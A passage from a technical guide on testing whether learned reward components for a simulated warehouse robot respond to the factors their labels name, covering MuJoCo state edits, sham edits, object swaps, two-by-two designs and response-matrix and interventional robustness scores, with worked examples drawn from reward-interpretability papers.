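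The second step often requires changing more than one number. Suppose the engineer wants to raise the robot's speed from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and its wheels have a radius of 0.1 metres. To roll at the new speed, the wheels must turn at 20 rad/s instead of 5. If the engineer changes only the body's velocity, the robot skids, and friction with the floor disturbs its subsequent motion.

MuJoCo lists the position of a fixed body, such as a shelf, as unsafe to change once the scene is compiled, because the change invalidates data that collision detection uses. The camera could then show the shelf in its new place while the robot drives through it. The recommended way to move the shelf is to edit the scene description and compile it again. Alternatively, the engineer can declare the shelf from the start as a "mocap" body, a fixed object whose position can be set directly. Restoring the integration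 state then also puts the shelf back, because that state includes mocap positions. It does not undo changes to masses and sizes, which are stored in the model.

MuJoCo can also put stationary objects to "sleep" to save computing time. This option is off by default and should stay off during tests. The documented events that wake an object do not include the loss of a fixed support, so a box asleep on a shelf could hang in the air after the engineer removes the shelf.

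### Stale contacts

MuJoCo doesn't update derived quantities when an engineer writes a new position. The location of every part, the list of contacts and the contact forces still describe the old state until the engineer calls the functions that compute them. MuJoCo computes them in a fixed order. It places all bodies, cameras and lights, then detects collisions, then handles velocities and motor forces, and then computes the contact forces.

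An engineer who stops after the first stage gets an updated camera image but an outdated contact list. Suppose the robot is parked and the engineer moves a shelf firmly against it. The image shows the shelf touching the robot, but C, which depends on the contact forces, is still 0. A learned component that correctly detects the contact outputs −1, and the engineer fails it because C is 0. A hand-written component that uses the same outdated forces outputs 0 and passes, although the test never registered a contact. Taking away a shelf that was touching the robot causes the opposite error, because C stays at 1 after the contact ends.

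The function `mj_forward` runs the whole sequence without advancing the clock, so the engineer should call it after every edit. The engineer should also call it at the end of the step, because `mj_step`, which advances the simulation, stops as soon as it has updated the state and leaves the contacts from the previous positions. At 0.5 metres per second and with physics steps of 2 milliseconds, the robot moves 1 millimetre per physics step. If it first touches the shelf within the last millimetre, the old contact list misses the collision, and C is wrong because the claim sheet defines it at the end of the step.

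Even a full recomputation can miss some values, because MuJoCo runs one of its force calculations only when a sensor requires the result. Reward code that uses the result without such a sensor may get zeros. This may have caused the zero contact forces in the Ant task. Users in the GitHub report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* found the same fault in Humanoid, a two-legged task.

### Overlapping objects

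If the engineer places a shelf partly inside the robot, MuJoCo treats the overlap as contact and pushes the two bodies apart, much as a damped spring would. Suppose the push is 2,500 m/s² of acceleration per metre of overlap and the robot has a mass of 40 kilograms (both figures are invented). An overlap of a tenth of a millimetre then produces a force of 10 newtons. An overlap of 20 centimetres produces 20,000 newtons, which adds 1 metre per second to the robot's speed in a single physics step.

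A "collision" component that measures severity would then output a very large penalty. One that only detects contact might output −1 as expected, but the engineer would have tested it on a scene that cannot occur. The "energy" and "progress" components would also change when the robot shot away from the shelf.

If positions, velocities or accelerations become too large, `mj_step` resets the simulation to its default state and raises a warning. An automatic test that ignores warnings would then score the components on the default scene, where nothing is wrong. The reset also sets the clock back, so the test should check that the simulation time has the expected value.

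The engineer can avoid overlap between the robot and the shelf by leaving a gap for the robot to close. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in a step of 0.1 seconds. If the front of the shelf is 3 centimetres ahead, the robot hits it partway through the step. The engineer should confirm that the robot hasn't bounced clear by the end of the step, because the claim sheet excludes a bounce that is already over.

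This edit also makes the aisle less clear, so a component that responds to nearness rather than collision would pass. A second edit places the shelf 6 centimetres ahead to separate the two explanations. The robot stops 1 centimetre short, so C stays at 0, and a faithful "collision" component should too.

### Moving the robot

Moving the robot to a shelf, instead of bringing a shelf to the robot, can change "progress", the reduction in distance to the delivery point during the step. Suppose the delivery point is 4 metres straight ahead. Driving 5 centimetres forward gives 5 centimetres of progress. If the engineer first moves the robot 3 metres sideways, the delivery point is 5 metres away at an angle, and the same drive brings the robot only 4 centimetres closer. "Progress" should fall by a fifth, and an engineer who expected no change would wrongly fail it.

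To test "collision", it is better to move the shelf than the robot, but testing whether "energy" ignores location requires moving the robot. The engineer can then either shift the delivery point by the same amount or leave it in place and use the factor function to calculate how much "progress" should change.

### Rewards that depend on more than one moment

A component can read the states both before and after the action. If the engineer edits only the later state, moving the robot 3 metres sideways, its distance to the delivery point rises from 4 to 4.96 metres within a tenth of a second. "Progress" then falls by 96 centimetres in a step that would normally add 5. No robot could make that movement, so the component's response is weak evidence about its label. The engineer should edit the earlier state and let the simulator compute the later one from the same action.

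The same mistake can happen inside the reward code. If the code stores the distance from the previous step and the engineer moves the robot without updating that value, "progress" again includes a jump that never took place.

Some networks receive several past frames so that they can detect motion; Atari agents usually get the last four. Suppose a "collision" network receives four images taken 0.1 seconds apart, and the engineer moves a person 1 metre to the side in the newest image only. The images now show someone moving at 10 metres per second, about as fast as a sprinter. To avoid this, the engineer can restore the simulator state used to render the oldest image, make the edit there, replay the recorded actions and render all four images again. If the edit changes the robot's path, the engineer also needs to recompute the factor functions at every frame.

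Simulators can also store history. MuJoCo keeps a buffer of past values for sensors with a delay, and writing a new position does not change those values, so a delayed distance sensor would keep reporting the aisle as it was before the edit. Atrey and colleagues caution that networks with internal memory may retain traces of earlier edits. If a reward component has such a memory, the engineer should restore it before each run.

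### Checking the edit

After each edit, the engineer compares every factor with its value in the unedited run. When the robot hits the shelf 3 centimetres ahead and stops there, C changes from 0 to 1 as intended. But the robot also moves 3 centimetres instead of 5, so "progress" should fall by 2 centimetres. Without this check, the engineer might mistake that drop for a fault and report that "progress" responds to collisions. Power at the start of the step is the same in both runs, so any change in "energy" must have another cause.

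Recomputing the factors only covers effects someone thought to list. A sham edit can reveal others. The engineer follows the whole procedure but writes the old values back, or moves the shelf away and returns it to exactly the same place. No component should change. This is especially useful when a test compares newly rendered images with recorded ones. For example, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored robot executions on images rendered again after the objects not named in the instruction were returned to their starting positions. A sham edit for that procedure would render the images again without moving anything.

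The simulator determines how close to zero the sham response should be. MuJoCo is deterministic, so a reloaded state leads to an identical next state on the same version and type of machine, provided the saved copy includes the previous accelerations, which the solver uses as its starting guess. Without them, the difference is tiny at first but can grow quickly once objects touch. A larger sham response usually means the copy left something else out, such as the random seed for camera noise. If part of the procedure is random by design, the engineer can repeat the sham edit many times to measure how much the components vary by chance.

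A sham edit cannot reveal a side effect of the change itself. If a new shelf casts a shadow over the robot, the shadow is absent from the sham run. To test the shadow's effect, the engineer could dim the light over the robot without adding a shelf.

The last check is to reject impossible states. For the warehouse, these include overlaps deeper than a millimetre at the start of the step, boxes floating in the air, and wheels whose speed does not match the robot's. The engineer should set these rules before looking at any component scores, to avoid the temptation to throw out edits that a component failed. Rejecting many edits can also narrow the test. If the rules remove nearly every edit with a heavy load, the test covers mostly lightly loaded robots. A state can also pass all the rules and still be unlike anything in the training data, which may itself make a component respond oddly.

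### Cancelling errors by editing twice

Some editing tools always change more than intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much one attribute of a text, such as positive sentiment, changes the score from a reward model for language models. It uses a language model to rewrite each text with only that attribute changed, but the rewrites also tidy up other things, such as spelling.

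Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Let R be the reward model's score and Re(y, w) the rewrite of text y that sets the attribute to w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For a text that starts without the attribute, the usual estimate of its effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

and the estimate from two rewrites is

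R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both texts in the second formula have been through the rewriter, so its habits affect both and tend to cancel out.

Reber and colleagues checked this with an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because the rewriter had also corrected the typos. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as they added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

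In a second test, the researchers measured how text length affected a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment. As they increased the share of positive reviews among the long ones, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length. The estimate from one rewrite stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from two rewrites remained stable.

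Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if those changes add to the score separately from the attribute under study. They present these conditions as sufficient, and they note that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite.

With a perfect state edit, the second edit restores the original state, and the two formulas give the same result. The method matters when the editing tool has side effects. For example, a tool might add or remove a shelf and then let the scene settle, during which the robot slows from 0.50 to 0.48 metres per second. An engineer who compared the edited state with the untouched one would attribute the lower speed to the shelf. Following RATE, the engineer would instead compare the state with the shelf to the state after the tool has removed it again. But by then the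 robot has settled twice and may have slowed to 0.46, because a loss of speed can accumulate, unlike a spelling correction, which changes nothing when repeated.

A simulator allows a better comparison because the engineer can restore the saved state exactly. In one run, the tool adds the shelf. The other is a sham edit, in which the tool adds nothing but still lets the scene settle. The robot moves at 0.48 metres per second in both runs, so the difference between them comes from the shelf. The second assumption still matters. If a faulty "collision" component responds to contact only above 0.49, it stays at 0 in both runs, and the engineer would conclude that it never responds to contact. The engineer can detect the slowdown by comparing the sham run with the untouched state, then set the speed back to 0.50 in both runs before applying the action.

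## Adding, removing and swapping objects

If a shelf is in the warehouse robot's path, an engineer can remove it, add a second shelf, replace it with a different object, or move it. Each edit can expose a different wrong rule in the "collision" component.

### What each edit tests

Removing an object tests whether the component depends on it. When the engineer removes the shelf from a fast-crash state, the component should rise from −1 to 0. If it stays at −1, something else in the state is enough to produce the penalty. The engineer should check the factor function C first, because the robot may have been touching a second shelf that is still there.

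A removal also needs a scale for judging the response. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes from the camera images the object that a driving model gives as the reason for its action, has the model plan again, and compares the change in its path with the change caused by blanking the cameras. The comparison provides a scale for the driving model, which is a policy and whose response has no natural unit. For the "collision" component, the natural unit is the penalty for a collision, which the claim sets at 1.

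Adding a second shelf against the robot's side tests whether the component counts contacts or only detects them. C is 1 however many shelves touch the robot, so the component should stay at −1. If the output drops to −2, the component counts contacts. A network that learned only from single collisions could do either. The engineer should also add a shelf where it cannot affect C, such as at the far end of the aisle but in view of the camera.

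An identity swap puts a different object in the same place. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines several such edits for a single-output model that scores a robot arm's progress. The edits alter images of successful runs and keep the arm's pose fixed. In a "wrong object" edit, the gripper holds something else while the target lies elsewhere in the scene. In a "target replacement", a different object of about the same size replaces the one named in the instruction. In an "empty grasp", the gripper keeps its opening but holds nothing. All three count as failures, whereas adding an irrelevant object in the background must leave the progress score unchanged. Xu and colleagues use these edits for training, but the edits would also serve as tests. Such tests are needed because Luo and colleagues found that one robot reward model barely distinguished opening the requested drawer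 from opening another.

A position swap tests whether the component responds to a location. If most logged crashes happened at one corner, a network could learn to respond to that corner instead of the shelf. The engineer picks two spots, A and B, and drives the robot to each, first with the shelf at A and then with the shelf at B. The component should output −1 only when the robot drives to the spot with the shelf. If it has learned location A, it outputs −1 whenever the robot drives there, even when the shelf is at B.

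Robot policies do make this mistake. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed which object an instruction asked for. Two policies followed the new instruction in 99–100% of runs when the new target stood where targets had stood in training. When it stood elsewhere, one policy followed the instruction in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. Another test gave two instructions, one for a red object and one for a blue object, in each of two layouts with the objects' positions swapped. A policy called Motus succeeded in 40% of single trials but followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs of trials with the same layout.

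Hand-written terms can depend on location by design. The "collision penalty" in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts 0.2 for every step that the working end of a robot arm spends inside a pillar. The pillars have no collision body, so the arm passes through them, and a factor function that reads contact forces, as C does, would stay at 0. The claim should therefore define the term as measuring presence in a forbidden region.

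### Testing two conditions together

A collision requires both an object and contact with it. A component that responds to only one of these can look correct if the engineer changes both at once, so the engineer should vary them separately in a two-by-two design.

Suppose a shelf stands 10 centimetres ahead of the robot. In a step of 0.1 seconds, the robot would travel 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second, so it hits the shelf, but at 0.5 metres per second it travels only 5 centimetres and stays clear. The engineer runs both speeds with and without the shelf. The claim sheet specifies a clear aisle for speed edits, but here the engineer wants the faster robot to reach the shelf. The table gives the output of four possible components, assuming the robot that hits the shelf is still touching it when the step ends.

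| Scene | Reads contact | Reads speed | Reads shelf in view | Reads speed or shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, fast | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shelf, slow | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| No shelf, fast | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No shelf, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four components agree on the first and last rows, so an engineer who compared only a fast crash with a slow drive down an empty aisle would pass them all.

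The *interaction* measures how much the effect of speed depends on the shelf:

I = (r[shelf, fast] − r[shelf, slow]) − (r[no shelf, fast] − r[no shelf, slow])

The interaction is −1 for the contact component, 0 for the speed and shelf components, and +1 for the component that responds to either. But it is not enough on its own, because a component that outputs −1 only for a slow robot in an empty aisle, and 0 in every other cell, also has an interaction of −1. The engineer should also compare each cell with the claim.

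A component that responds only when contact and high speed occur together still passes the test, because the design includes no slow collision. The edit that puts a shelf 3 centimetres in front of a slow robot adds one.

### The first object edits on a learned reward

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell tested learned rewards by editing objects. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. Their networks had a single output.

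In one grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. A network learned by regression to predict this reward from images taken before and after each move of an expert agent. The correct method is to find the goal in the earlier image and check whether the agent covers it in the later one. A saliency map suggested that the network was using only the later image.

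An agent that reaches the goal hides it from view. The researchers therefore guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible in the later image and 1 if none was. On ordinary moves this rule gives the right answer every time. They tested it with scenes that never occur in the game:

| Edited scene | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | About 0 |
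| Many goals | 1 | Large negative number |

Removing the goal confirmed that the network treated "no goal visible" as success. In the scene with many goals, the output fell far below 0, whereas a network that only detected visible goals would have stayed at 0. Michaud and colleagues therefore corrected the guess, concluding that the network penalised visible goals instead of rewarding their absence.

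In an environment with goals in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative instead of 0 at other times. Even so, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct one, in both environments. The learned reward was still higher when the agent reached a goal than when it didn't, which was enough to guide the agent.

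Good behaviour from a trained policy is therefore weak evidence that a label is faithful. If an engineer had named this output "goal reached", a chart of it would have shown about 0 when the agent succeeded.

The wrong rule could also cause harm. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal from the grid once the agent reaches it. The learned reward would be high for the empty grid, as if the agent had succeeded, so the agent would seek out that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

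### The score on the screen

The same researchers trained networks to predict when a player scores in two Atari games. In Breakout, the output depended mostly on the ball's position, which is reasonable. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display.

Breakout shows a score too, but its display changes one step after the reward arrives. Seaquest updates the display immediately, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that some pixels changed, without reading the digits. When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's output became much noisier.

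A warehouse robot could have a similar problem. Suppose its camera can see a warning lamp on its front that lights up when the bumper switch closes. A "collision" network might learn to detect the lamp instead of collisions. The engineer can test this by switching the lamp off during a crash and on in an empty aisle, leaving C unchanged in both cases. If the lamp lit up one step late, the network couldn't use it for the current step.

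Hiding the score also showed that a change in the learned reward's output poorly predicts how well a policy will perform. In Seaquest, where hiding the score made the learned reward noisy, a policy trained on that reward achieved a return of 540, or 58% of the 934 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. In Breakout, where the learned reward had not changed, the return was 90, or 35% of the 259 achieved with the true reward.

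Michaud and colleagues note that their methods are limited because the size of a change in reward outputs does not show how much behaviour will change. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes all the outputs and no behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best states changes the outputs little but can change what the agent does. The scaling example is less of a problem for testing labels, because people read component values off charts, and a penalty ten times too large misleads them even if the policy stays the same. The researchers also warn that such tests can give a false sense of security, because they can miss faults.

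### Expected orderings in Crafter

A few hand-made scenes can refute a rule, but they cannot show how often a network gets something right. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested an agent's value function, the network that estimates future reward, by editing objects in thousands of states from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials and makes tools. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls.

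They saved 10,000 episodes played by the trained agent. Crafter can describe a state as a list of symbols, which lets an experimenter change a single entry. For each chosen state, they made several edited versions and used the game's rules to rank them by the value each should have, a ranking they call the *expected ordering*. A state counts as a success if the network's values follow the whole ordering.

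| Test | What the edits change | Expected ordering | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Swap the agent's possessions between an early and a late state of the same episode | Late possessions give the lower value in both states | 8,906 of 10,000 (89.1%) |
| Diamond | Diamond present or absent, iron pickaxe present or absent | Highest value with both present | 3,330 of 3,483 (95.61%) |
| Iron | Iron present or absent, stone pickaxe present or absent | Highest value with both present | 5,757 of 6,567 (87.67%) |
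| Plant | Ripe plant becomes unripe | Higher value when ripe | 1,870 of 1,883 (99.31%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a network with random outputs would pass the plant test half the time but each of the other tests only a quarter of the time. In the inventory test, 100 episodes had identical early and late possessions, so no network could have passed them. Without those episodes, the pass rate is 89.96%.

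The inventory result makes sense because each achievement gives reward only once, so an agent with many items has usually collected most of the available reward. The agent has no memory, so the value network uses the inventory as a sign of how far the episode has progressed.

The diamond test has the same two-by-two design as the shelf test, with two precautions that also apply to a warehouse. Removing a pickaxe means little if the agent can immediately make another, so Naderi and colleagues excluded states with enough materials to make one. This removed 21 states from the diamond test and 3,281 from the iron test. They also had to choose what would fill the gap left by a removed object. They replaced diamonds with stone, which keeps the path blocked, but they caution that stone is not fully neutral because the agent can mine it too. An engineer who removes a shelf may likewise reveal a wall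 or a person behind it.

The diamond ordering is also weaker evidence of a conjunction than it looks, because a network that added 1 for a diamond and 0.5 for a pickaxe would also give its highest value to the state with both, and pass the test. Other results make that explanation less likely, since extra possessions generally lower the value. With stone, the effect is so strong that even having the required pickaxe typically lowers the value.

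Naderi and colleagues' test of water addresses the problem by comparing differences. They made eight versions of each state by varying the agent's health, its internal water level and whether water was in view, then calculated how much visible water added to the value for each combination of health and internal water. It should add the most when both are low, and it did in 82.25% of 9,473 states. The equivalent figure for food was 83.24%.

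### What orderings leave out

An ordering test ignores the size of a response. If a "collision" component drops from 0 to −0.001 when the robot hits a shelf, it ranks the two states correctly and passes, although the claimed drop is 1. The faulty grid-world reward would also pass an ordering test in the environment with two goals, because it ranked reaching a goal above not reaching one, even though both values were wrong.

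A strict ordering also can't be used to check whether two outputs are equal. In the shelf test, three of the four cells should be exactly 0. A component with outputs of −1, −0.6, −0.3 and 0 correctly gives the collision the lowest output, but it also responds to two scenes without contact. Engineers can avoid both problems by recording how much each edit changes the output and averaging over many edits.

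Orderings remain useful when the claim gives no exact size, as may happen with a component that a network learned from human preferences.

### Rewards and anticipation

The correct ordering for a value function can be wrong for a reward component, because a value function should reflect expected future reward, while a reward component usually describes the current step. When the agent faces a diamond with the right pickaxe in hand, the value should rise before the agent collects anything. If a shelf stands just out of the robot's reach, the value should fall because a crash may follow, but "collision" should stay at 0 until there is contact.

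Learned rewards can anticipate by accident. One way is through *potential shaping*, which adds an extra term to a reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The extra terms largely cancel over an episode, so shaping does not change which policies are best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one generally cannot tell a plain reward from a shaped one using expert demonstrations, because they show only good behaviour. A reward inferred from demonstrations may therefore contain some anticipation, and it can lead to bad behaviour if the environment later responds differently to the same actions.

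Suppose Φ is minus the probability of a crash, and γ is 1 for simplicity. As the robot approaches a shelf, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the shaped "collision" component is −0.3. If the robot turns away and the probability returns to 0.1, the component is +0.3. The shaping doesn't change the best policy, but a chart of the component shows a penalty and then a reward for "collision", even though no collision occurred.

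Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that people who give feedback may introduce the same effect, because they tend to reward progress towards a goal. To counter this, they search for a potential that makes the learned reward simpler, for example by bringing most of its values close to 0. In a grid world with one rewarded square, this recovered something close to the original reward from three shaped versions. Rewards learned from preferences remained noisy, however, which suggests that they contained real errors as well as shaping. Fu and colleagues instead train two networks together, one for the reward and one for the shaping. They prove that the reward network recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. An engineer could then label and test that network alone.

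Some designers want a reward component to respond before an event happens. Xu and colleagues, for example, add a shaping term based on predicted progress to the task's own reward. A component like this can have a faithful label, such as "change in expected progress", as long as the claim explicitly allows for a response before the event.

### A shelf, a person and a curtain

An identity swap on the "collision" component can use a shelf, a person and a hanging curtain. The engineer places each with its front surface 3 centimetres ahead of the slow robot, at the same height, and replays the same action. The engineer has to keep the person still, because many simulators make people step aside.

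Suppose the contact forces at the end of the step are 200 newtons for the shelf, 80 for the person and 1 for the curtain (all invented). With a threshold of 5 newtons, C is 1 for the shelf and the person and 0 for the curtain. The output should therefore be the same for the shelf and the person, even though the forces differ, because severity is not part of the claim.

| Shelf | Person | Curtain | Meaning under the claim |
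|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | The component passes this swap |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | It misses collisions with people, perhaps because it learned what shelves look like |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | It responds to a touch that is too light to count, or to anything in the path |
| −1 | −2.5 | 0 | It penalises people more heavily, which this claim does not allow |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It misses slow collisions, so the swap reveals nothing about identity |

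If all three outputs are −1, the engineer can repeat the swap at 6 centimetres to check whether the component is responding to nearness.

An output of −2.5 for the person would be right if the label described a collision penalty that varies with the kind of obstacle. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, notes that some designers set penalties this way. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) subtracts 1 for hitting a static obstacle, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a cyclist and 2.5 for a child. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle, and also penalises coming too close to a person but not to an obstacle. If an engineer moved both objects just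 out of reach in that paper's simulator, the penalty for the obstacle should disappear but part of the penalty for the person should remain.

The claim sheet lists shelves, walls, people and other robots, but not curtains. This makes no difference for a curtain that pushes back with 1 newton, but a heavy one that pushes back with 8 newtons would count as a collision under the formula for C, even though the list leaves it out. The engineer has to decide whether it counts before looking at the component's output. Existing systems treat contact differently. *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot push through curtains and empty boxes but not through fixed obstacles. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate how badly each object tolerates contact, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one scene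 a toy bear gets 3 and a wine glass 8. Both systems are planners, but a designer could build either rule into a reward.

Replacing a shelf with a curtain changes both the object's appearance and its stiffness, so a correct result does not show which one the component used. Simulators store these properties separately, so the engineer can run another two-by-two test by adding a rigid panel that looks like a curtain and a soft sheet that looks like a shelf. The panel should produce −1 and the sheet 0. If the results are reversed, the component is responding to appearance.

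A component can pass this test only if its inputs contain the information needed to tell the objects apart. The rigid panel stops the robot, while the soft sheet lets it continue at nearly 0.5 metres per second, so the speed after the step distinguishes them. If the network receives only the image and the speed from before the step, its inputs are the same for the panel and a real curtain, and training cannot make the label faithful for both.

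## Measuring wanted and unwanted responses

An engineer who applies four edits to each of 2,000 states and scores two components each time gets 16,000 changes in output. They then have to summarize these changes in a few numbers without averaging away the faults that the edits exposed.

A *response matrix* has a row for each component and a column for each edit. Each cell holds the average size of the change:

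Mᵢⱼ = Eₛ |rᵢ(editⱼ(s)) − rᵢ(s)|

Here s is a starting state, editⱼ(s) is that state after edit j, rᵢ is the output of component i after the same recorded action, and Eₛ is the average over starting states. In each row, the cell for the component's own factor holds its on-target response, and the other cells hold its off-target responses. The averages depend on the starting states used, and a trained policy may visit quite different states.

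The formula uses absolute values because opposite changes would cancel in a plain average. Suppose a faulty "collision" component outputs −0.3 when the robot turns away from its loaded side and 0 when it turns towards it. Reversing the turn lowers the output by 0.3 in half the states and raises it by 0.3 in the other half. The plain average of these changes is 0, but M is 0.3.

Absolute values lose the direction of a change. A component that rises by 1 on contact has the same entry as one that falls by 1, even though a chart of the first would show a bonus for crashing. The engineer should keep a second table with the signed averages. Absolute values also make noise look like a response. If camera noise gives each output a standard deviation of 0.01, two scores of the same unchanged state differ by about 0.011 on average. An extra column for a sham edit, which leaves the state unchanged,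 measures this noise floor.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The four edits cause a contact, raise the power at the wheels by 100 watts, move an obstacle closer without contact, and change the colour of the floor. The "energy" penalty here is 0.005 per watt, half the rate on the claim sheet, so adding 100 watts should change the component by 0.50.

| Component | Contact | +100 W power | Obstacle closer | Floor colour | Expected on-target response |
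|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| "Energy" | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

*On-target recovery* is the measured on-target response divided by the expected one. It is 0.60/1.00 = 60% for "collision" and 0.48/0.50 = 96% for "energy". These figures assume signed averages of −0.60 and −0.48. If the signed average for contact were −0.40, the "collision" component would rise in some states, and 60% would overstate its recovery.

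The *off-target share* is the sum of a row's off-target responses divided by the sum of the whole row:

- "Collision": (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05) / (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.60/1.20 = 50%
- "Energy": (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) / (0.02 + 0.48 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.04/0.52 = 7.7%

The columns also show how one change affects several components. When the robot draws 100 watts more, "energy" changes by 0.48 and "collision" by 0.25. If both components have a weight of 1, about a third of the movement on an engineer's chart appears under "collision", and the engineer may look for an obstacle that isn't there.

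Before filling in the matrix, the engineer should subtract expected off-target changes, such as the drop in "progress" when a shelf stops the robot short.

### How the choice of edits affects the share

Suppose the engineer had raised the power by 10 watts instead of 100. If "energy" is linear, its on-target response shrinks to 0.048, while its responses to contact, obstacles and floor colour stay the same. Its off-target share rises from 7.7% to 0.04/0.088 = 45%, although the component hasn't changed. Its recovery is still 96%, because the expected response shrinks by the same factor.

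The choice of edits affects the share as much as their size does. If the engineer leaves out the obstacle edit, the share for "collision" falls from 50% to 33%. If the engineer tests ten floor colours as separate edits, each with a response of 0.05, the share rises from 50% to 64%. If the engineer averages the off-target cells instead of adding them, edits that the component ignores lower the result. The average for "collision" is 0.20, and three more such edits would halve it to 0.10.

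One remedy is to take the size of each edit from the robot's log, for example the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the factor, and to fix the list of edits before the test. Another is to compare each off-target response with the expected on-target response. For example, moving the obstacle closer produces 30% of the penalty that a collision does, and this figure doesn't depend on the other edits on the list. For "energy", the engineer can convert the responses to watts and report that contact changes the component as much as 4 watts would. Either way, readers need the full matrix, since they can't recover it from the share.

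### The interventional robustness score

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score based on the worst case instead of the average. The score was designed for networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, called features. Ideally, each feature responds to only one factor of the image, such as the size or position of an object, much as a faithful reward component should.

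Let Z_L be the feature, G_I the factor it should follow and G_J the other factors. The notation do(G ← g) means that somebody sets G to the value g, as opposed to picking out cases in which G happened to equal g. Picking out the fast steps from the robot's log also picks out most of the crashes, but setting the speed does not. The score takes four steps:

1. Hold the feature's own factor at g_I and compare its average output with its average output after also setting the other factors to g_J. The distance d between the two is the post-interventional disagreement: PIDA = d(E[Z_L | do(G_I ← g_I)], E[Z_L | do(G_I ← g_I, G_J ← g_J)]).
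2. Take the largest disagreement over all values g_J. This is MPIDA.
3. Average MPIDA over the values of g_I, weighted by how often each occurs. This is EMPIDA(L|I,J).
4. Divide by the same quantity with no factor held fixed and all of them free to change, and subtract the result from 1.

The interventional robustness score is therefore

IRS = 1 − EMPIDA(L|I,J) / EMPIDA(L|∅,all)

A score of 1 means that the other factors have no effect on the output, and a score of 0 means that changing them can move the output as far as changing all the factors can.

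Consider an invented "collision" component with these average outputs, where all four combinations are equally common:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | −0.4 |
| Contact | −0.6 | −1.0 |

Without contact, the average output is −0.2, and setting the speed moves it by at most 0.2. With contact, the average is −0.8, and setting the speed again moves it by at most 0.2, so EMPIDA is 0.2. With nothing fixed, the average is −0.5 and the largest deviation from it is 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

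Suter and colleagues score an unnamed feature against every factor and keep the highest score. An engineer testing a named component should instead use only the factor given by its label. A "collision" component that reads only speed scores 1 if speed is taken as the factor it should respond to, and 0 if contact is.

### A feature that looked well separated

Suter and colleagues trained five models with ten features each on images of simple shapes that varied in shape, size, orientation and position. They then ranked all 50 features by three measures. One was based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A feature scores well on this measure if it shares information with only one factor, such as size. Another was based on how useful each feature was for predicting each factor.

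The feature Z₆ ranked in the top 33% by mutual information and the top 18% by usefulness for prediction, but in the bottom 4% by robustness. Its average output was almost linear in the size of the shape. But changing the horizontal position, vertical position or orientation could also change the output a lot, even when the size stayed the same. Suter and colleagues explain that these relationships were noisier, and that some of the effect came from several factors acting together. Measures that compare the feature with one factor at a time miss these joint effects.

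Mutual information can completely miss a dependence, as it does for the component that depends on load and turning. If all combinations are equally common, knowing only the robot's turning direction or only which side carries the load does not help predict the output. The mutual information is therefore zero in both cases, even though changing either factor moves the output by 0.3.

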